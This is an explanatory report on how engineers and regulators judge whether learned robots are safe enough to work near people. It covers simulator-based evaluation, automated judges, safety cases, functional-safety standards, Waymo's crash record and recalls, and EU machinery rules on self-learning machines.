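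Suppose engineers choose 60 floors at random and make one real and one simulated stop on each. The robot stops in time on 48 floors (80%) in the real tests and 54 (90%) in simulation, so the simulator overestimates the success rate by 10 percentage points. In 1,000 more simulated stops on other floors, the robot stops in time in 94%. Subtracting the 10 points gives a corrected estimate of 84%. The real stops alone would give 80%, but the robot's lower simulated success rate on those 60 floors (90% rather than 94%) suggests that they were slightly harder than average.

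The gain in precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual stops. If it was wrong about only six of the 60, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 for the real stops alone. Without the simulator, the engineers would need about 103 real stops to match that. If the simulated and real results were unrelated, the standard error would be 6.5 points, and the engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. More simulated stops wouldn't help, because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the 60 pairs.

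Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern on a real arm that handled toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials, the method saved more than 25% of hardware trials when the correlation between paired results was 0.72, and more than 20% when it was 0.59. It saved no trials when the correlation was about −0.05. Their confidence intervals are valid even if the simulator is poor, as long as the real trials are drawn at random from the conditions the robot will face. Wan and colleagues add that engineers would have to measure the correction again after retraining the policy.

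The method helps much less with rare accidents. If one real stop in 1,000 ends in a collision that the simulator never shows, there is a 94% chance that 60 pairs will include no such collision. The engineers would then see no bias to correct, and the interval would still be too wide to rule out a collision rate of one in 50 stops.

### Can automated judges be trusted?

Judging whether each simulated run succeeded takes people a long time, so many researchers use a vision-language model instead. In their survey, Wan and colleagues find that cheaper and faster judges usually provide less information about the task.

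They also point out that a judge's accuracy on real recordings may not carry over to generated video. One judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two, which its developers attributed to visual errors made by the world model. Yet two of the world-model evaluations in the survey, WorldEval and WorldGym, did not measure their judge's error rate on generated runs. The judge in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* was checked on 48 real episodes, which is useful but doesn't show how accurately it judges generated ones.

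A judge's errors can make failure rates very inaccurate without changing how policies rank. Suppose a judge misses 10% of failures and wrongly marks 5% of successes as failures. Two policies that fail in 2% and 4% of runs would appear to fail in 6.7% and 8.4%. The ranking is correct, but the first policy's measured failure rate is more than three times its true rate.

A pass-or-fail score can also count the simulator's mistakes against the policy. If an object vanishes from the video while the robot is carrying it, the run counts as a failure. *RoboWorld* (2026) instead scores progress from 0 to 5, so the policy gets credit for what it did before the video went wrong. Its judge checks the wrist camera's view for visual errors, which are most common there, and measures progress from the fixed cameras.

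To assess safety, the judge must check for harm as well as task success. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that check the two separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. They recommend reporting how often a judge wrongly passes a run separately from how often it wrongly fails one. Wrongly passing a run that ended in a collision is a more serious error than wrongly failing a run.

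### Predicting harm before the hardware test

None of these comparisons measures whether a simulator can predict how often a robot will hurt someone or break something. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) rightly states that a world model should preserve the real risks as well as the success rates and the ranking. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025), Yang, Eppner and colleagues propose using a policy's simulated results to calculate the probability that its real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold. The same calculation for a collision rate would be much more useful to a robot's owner than a correlation. Kim plans 500 real trials to test whether the simulated boundary between success and failure holds on hardware.

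A convincing test would require the simulation team to publish its predictions before anyone runs the robot. For each policy and floor, the team would predict a range for the collision rate, the largest contact force and the closest approach to a person. Publishing first matters because simulators have many adjustable settings. Badithela and colleagues, for example, adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy did as well as possible. Their correction allows for any resulting bias, but without a correction that bias would remain in the prediction.

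An outside team would then run the same kind of trial as for the safety methods, placing padded dummies among the foam pallets and including some floors that nobody had used to build the simulator. If the simulator predicted a collision in 2% of stops but the true rate was 6%, the team would have about an 85% chance of seeing nine or more collisions in 200 stops, compared with about 2% if the prediction was right.

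Supporters would expect most of the real rates to fall within the published ranges, even on the new floors. Critics would expect collisions on floors where the simulator had predicted almost none. Tests with dummies would not show whether the results hold around people, because a dummy doesn't step aside, freeze or walk into the robot's path as a person might.

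## How much evidence is enough to let a robot work near people?

Test results alone can't settle whether the braking robot, tested so far with dummies and foam pallets, may drive among people, because the acceptable failure rate depends on what the robot could hit. One failed stop in 1,000 may be acceptable for a robot that bumps into cardboard boxes but not for one that crosses a hospital corridor. Engineers therefore make the results part of a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

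### From a list of hazards to a safety case

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, lays down the core of the process. A manufacturer must determine the machine's limits, including foreseeable misuse, identify the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each, and reduce those that need it. Designing a hazard out takes priority over protective devices, and warnings to users come last. With testing and monitoring added, the steps for the braking robot might be:

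1. Define the conditions of use. The robot carries crates at up to 2 m/s, in corridors closed to the public, on floors that allow braking of at least 1.5 m/s².
2. List the hazards. A person may step out from behind a pallet, a distance reading may arrive late, or a forklift may leak oil.
3. Set an acceptable risk. Suppose the owner and the staff agree on at most one collision with a person in ten years.
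4. Assign safeguards. The safety filter assumes a wet floor and allows for late readings, and staff close any corridor with an oil spill.
5. Test the safeguards under the listed conditions, and search for conditions that nobody listed.
6. Argue in the safety case that the remaining risk is below the limit.
7. Monitor the robot at work, and reopen the argument when something contradicts it.

Engineers can need far less testing if they split the risk of a collision into how often people step into the robot's path and how often it then fails to stop. At 200 deliveries a day, the robot makes 73,000 a year. To show that it meets the limit by counting collisions in ordinary work, engineers would need about 2.2 million deliveries without one, which would take 30 years. But suppose people step into the robot's path once in 1,000 deliveries, or 73 times a year. The limit then allows one failed emergency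 stop in 730. About 2,190 consecutive successful stops in front of a dummy would show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit, and at a minute each they would take less than 37 hours.

This shortcut relies on the one-in-1,000 figure, which the engineers can only get by watching people in the building. If staff come to trust the brakes and step out three times as often, the collision rate triples even though the robot performs no worse. The engineers therefore have to monitor people's behavior as well as collisions.

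Tests under chosen changes provide evidence about the conditions tested, and failure searches can find more conditions to test. The owner can use worst-case calculations to decide what to monitor. For example, if a robot stays within its limit as long as no more than 4.4% of floors turn oily, someone needs to track the share of floors that are oily. If the robot will keep learning at work, the safety case also needs evidence about its exploration. SOOPER's training runs on a real car provide this kind of evidence, but five runs are too few to support a strict limit.

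### Safeguards that engineers can certify

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes sure protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed. Its practitioners would rather surround a learned policy with simple safeguards, such as a speed limit, a force limit or a bumper that cuts the power, than have to judge the policy itself. A 100 kg robot has 200 joules of kinetic energy at 2 m/s and 50 at 1 m/s, so a speed limit makes every collision milder, whatever caused it. Some companies build their products around this idea. According to Mint, Cobot's wheeled robots move at walking speed and don't grip very strongly.

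Engineers can also calculate how reliable a simple safeguard is from the known failure rates of its sensors, relays and processors, and can duplicate parts to make it more reliable. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades protective functions by integrity level. At level 2, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network. To show the same reliability by observation, one robot would have to run for three million hours, or 342 years, without a dangerous failure.

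However, the calculated rate covers only failures caused by broken parts. A robot whose brake controller meets level 2 can still hit the pallet on a wet floor if the designers assumed a dry one. Safeguards are also becoming more complex. Mint describes safety systems for humanoid robots that combine data from several sensors so that the robot stops only when conditions are unsafe. If such a system uses a learned network to recognise people, engineers still have to certify a network.

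Critics object more broadly that engineers can already handle collision avoidance well, and that the neglected problem is whether a learned model selects the right action. A slow, gentle robot can still put plastic on a hot stove, and no force limit would prevent that. They also say that established standards, including IEC 61508, were designed for machines with fixed rules, so there is no accepted method for certifying a learned controller.

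They are right that a speed or force limit can't be used to judge a decision. But the evidence doesn't support treating collisions as a solved problem, at least for mobile robots. Even the SAFTER filter failed in 39% of runs on its least familiar map.

### What self-driving cars have shown

Developers of learned robots want regulators to accept statistical evidence, such as failure counts, because nobody can check a large network's reasoning line by line. Self-driving cars are the most developed test of this idea.

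Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven when Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, published *Driving to Safety* (2016). They calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

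Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, therefore combines several kinds of evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes its safety case, in which the criteria for dangerous behaviour include how severe a crash could be and the car's role in the conflict. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's guidelines for approving a release. Their twelve criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will drive, and reduces known risks, and whether monitoring can catch new ones. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make this case. Waymo wrote the criteria itself, so meeting them does not show that an outside body would accept the remaining risk.

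Waymo's results after release are very good. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
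| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer of the most serious crashes than human drivers would have had, or 55 fewer. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, even if the estimate for human drivers is exact.

Independent researchers found a similar pattern in older data. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. In Austin, however, their overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

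This is strong evidence that a system with learned components can be much safer than human drivers in the conditions where it has driven. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because Waymo has not yet driven far enough to analyse fatal crashes separately. The miles come from many versions of the software, and the human benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo's most serious recent problem arose.

Waymo opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. At the launch, its engineers said that construction and police activity can differ on freeways, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. After several cars drove into freeway construction sites, the company paused the service in May 2026, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three robotaxis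 drove into another construction zone, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state banned the driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

Waymo had already identified this hazard, so a longer list of hazards would not have prevented the problem. Its tests of the summer repair must have missed some kinds of closure. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem either, because the recall documents list eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recall covered all 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo was still working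 on a permanent repair.

An earlier recall more closely resembles the example of the braking robot on a wet floor. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter from the US road safety regulator, describes software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads. In San Antonio, floodwater swept an empty robotaxi into a creek. SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026) suggests that Waymo had probably overcorrected, since its earlier cars had stopped in traffic for small puddles. If so, a fix for needless stops created a more dangerous error. As a temporary measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, which in effect narrowed the conditions of use in the safety case.

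The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles because they all ran software with the same flaw. When robots share a policy, a rare condition that makes one fail will probably make the others fail, so a safety case can't treat their failures as independent. A shared condition can also overload the people who help them. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, many robotaxis stalled while requesting confirmation at the same time, and Waymo said this overwhelmed its human monitors. A safety case for KnowNo or any other system that requests help has to allow for many robots requesting it at once.

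### What the rules require

The safety standard that applies to a robot depends on where it works and how it moves. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots, in February 2025. The second part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), covers the installation, operation and maintenance of robots in industrial settings. The revision makes functional-safety requirements more explicit (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*). That helps engineers who certify a speed limit or an emergency stop, but it doesn't give the critics the method they want for certifying a learned policy.

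It is harder to say which standard covers the braking robot. Driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4. ISO has a working draft for other mobile robots in workplaces closed to the public. If the robot moves to a hotel or a shop, it comes under ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for service robots. The second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was still a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It sets requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people. ISO's summary of the draft covers contact and functional safety but doesn't mention learning.

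Standards for road vehicles deal more directly with unforeseen conditions. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers cars in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation, like a filter built for the wrong floor. It calls for developers to look for dangerous situations, including unknown ones, and to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes avoiding unreasonable risk as the principle behind both standards. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a full safety case, including for machine learning, and continued measurement after release. It doesn't set a pass mark, so developers have to justify their own.

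The clearest rules on learning after release are in the EU's machinery regulation. It takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces an older directive. It doesn't cover road vehicles, or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, but it will apply to a robot that goes on learning in a warehouse. The European Union uses the term "self-evolving behaviour" and sets several conditions:

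- The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale and that could arise from its intended evolution.
- The machine must stay within a defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- Software that performs safety functions must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
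- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while it is learning.

The regulation therefore permits learning after release but limits what the robot may change. The braking robot could learn better routes while its filter stays fixed. It probably could not decide that a floor is dry and raise the braking rate that the filter assumes, unless the manufacturer had shown that this could never create a danger. The manufacturer would have to show the same for a method like SafeOpt, which widens its own safe set as it learns. The regulation's requirements cover the conditions that the manufacturer foresees and foreseeable abnormal situations, but not conditions that no one could have foreseen. Wet floors are clearly covered, as is spilled oil in a building with forklifts.

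Under the regulation, designers must also avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration. A manufacturer would therefore struggle to justify a robot that is safe only if someone watches it all day, as in HG-DAgger.

A learned safeguard faces stricter checks than a simple one. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessment, including safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear whether this includes a network that stops learning before sale. The certification firm Intertek (2025) thinks it does, because the network's behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, a frozen network that detects people would need an outside assessment if it performed a safety function.

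If a network only improves performance or convenience, its maker does not have to meet the EU's additional requirements for high-risk AI, as Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy explains in *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026). This gives manufacturers a reason to leave safety to simple components, as functional-safety engineers prefer. The document also includes the UK government's view that few machines currently count as high-risk.

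These rules are still changing. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moves the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery regulation. The European Commission must have the detailed rules in force by 2 August 2028. They will cover risk management, data quality, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that their effect will depend on details the Commission has yet to write. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers may use those adopted under the AI Act.

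### Humanoids

Existing standards also have a gap for humanoid robots, because most assume that a robot is fixed in place or stable when it stands still (IEEE, 2025). Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and a safety engineer told Mint that one could fall over and crush someone if it lost power.

Two mishaps drew wide attention in 2026. One humanoid danced out of control in a restaurant, and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. Makers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody has published how many hours these robots have spent near people, so we can't calculate a rate. Even if 1,000 humanoids had each worked 100 hours among people without a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as three serious injuries per 100,000 hours. For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, that is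 about one every 17 years. Some humanoids have little contact with people, such as those Agility has placed in a car-parts factory, which work inside a Plexiglas cage.

Makers are trying different remedies. Neura Robotics says its 80 kg humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate puts its robots on wheels and places the battery in the base.

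ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, a standard for robots that need power to stay balanced. It was a committee draft in June 2026, and Mint reports that ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. The standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, so it would not have covered the restaurant or the performance.

### What would settle the dispute

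The parties disagree partly because nobody has collected the facts that would settle the question. American rules require robotaxi operators to report any physical contact with a person, vehicle or property, however slight. Waymo reported 797 crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Outside researchers can use these reports to check the company's claims, but the president of the IIHS warned that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. The system would also miss events like the closed-lane incidents, because the cars touched nothing.

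Companies that put robots near people could share reports of every contact and near miss, along with the hours the robots worked near them. If functional-safety engineers are right, most serious injuries in these reports should involve a robot whose speed limit, force limit or emergency stop was missing, broken or wrongly set, whereas their critics would expect many to involve a robot that stayed within all its limits and did the wrong thing.

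Regulators would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable. Self-driving cars can be compared with human drivers, but people still disagree about who should decide. Baron reports that Waymo's co-chief executive thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety, while a Californian state senator objected that local officials had no power to regulate the cars. For a delivery robot, the benchmark could be the injury rate of people who push carts or drive forklifts in the same building, but a household robot has no obvious equivalent.

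Once a limit is in place, regulators could define how developers can use statistical evidence to show that a robot meets it. Suppose the limit is one injury per million hours near people. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day would need just over six months without an injury to show that it meets the limit. If the true rate were ten times the limit, the first injury would come after about six days on average. Nobody should run such a trial unless certified speed and force limits keep the likely injuries minor, so developers need the functional-safety engineers' safeguards to collect their statistics.

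The regulators would also have to decide which software changes restart the count. If every update restarts it and the company updates its robots monthly, the company would need more than 6,000 robots to finish a count before the next update. A robot that learns while it works changes its policy all the time, so its count would never finish. For such robots, the regulators would have to approve the learning method and its limits instead of each policy. Each trial would then be a complete period of learning, and the count would include any harm the robot did during that period.
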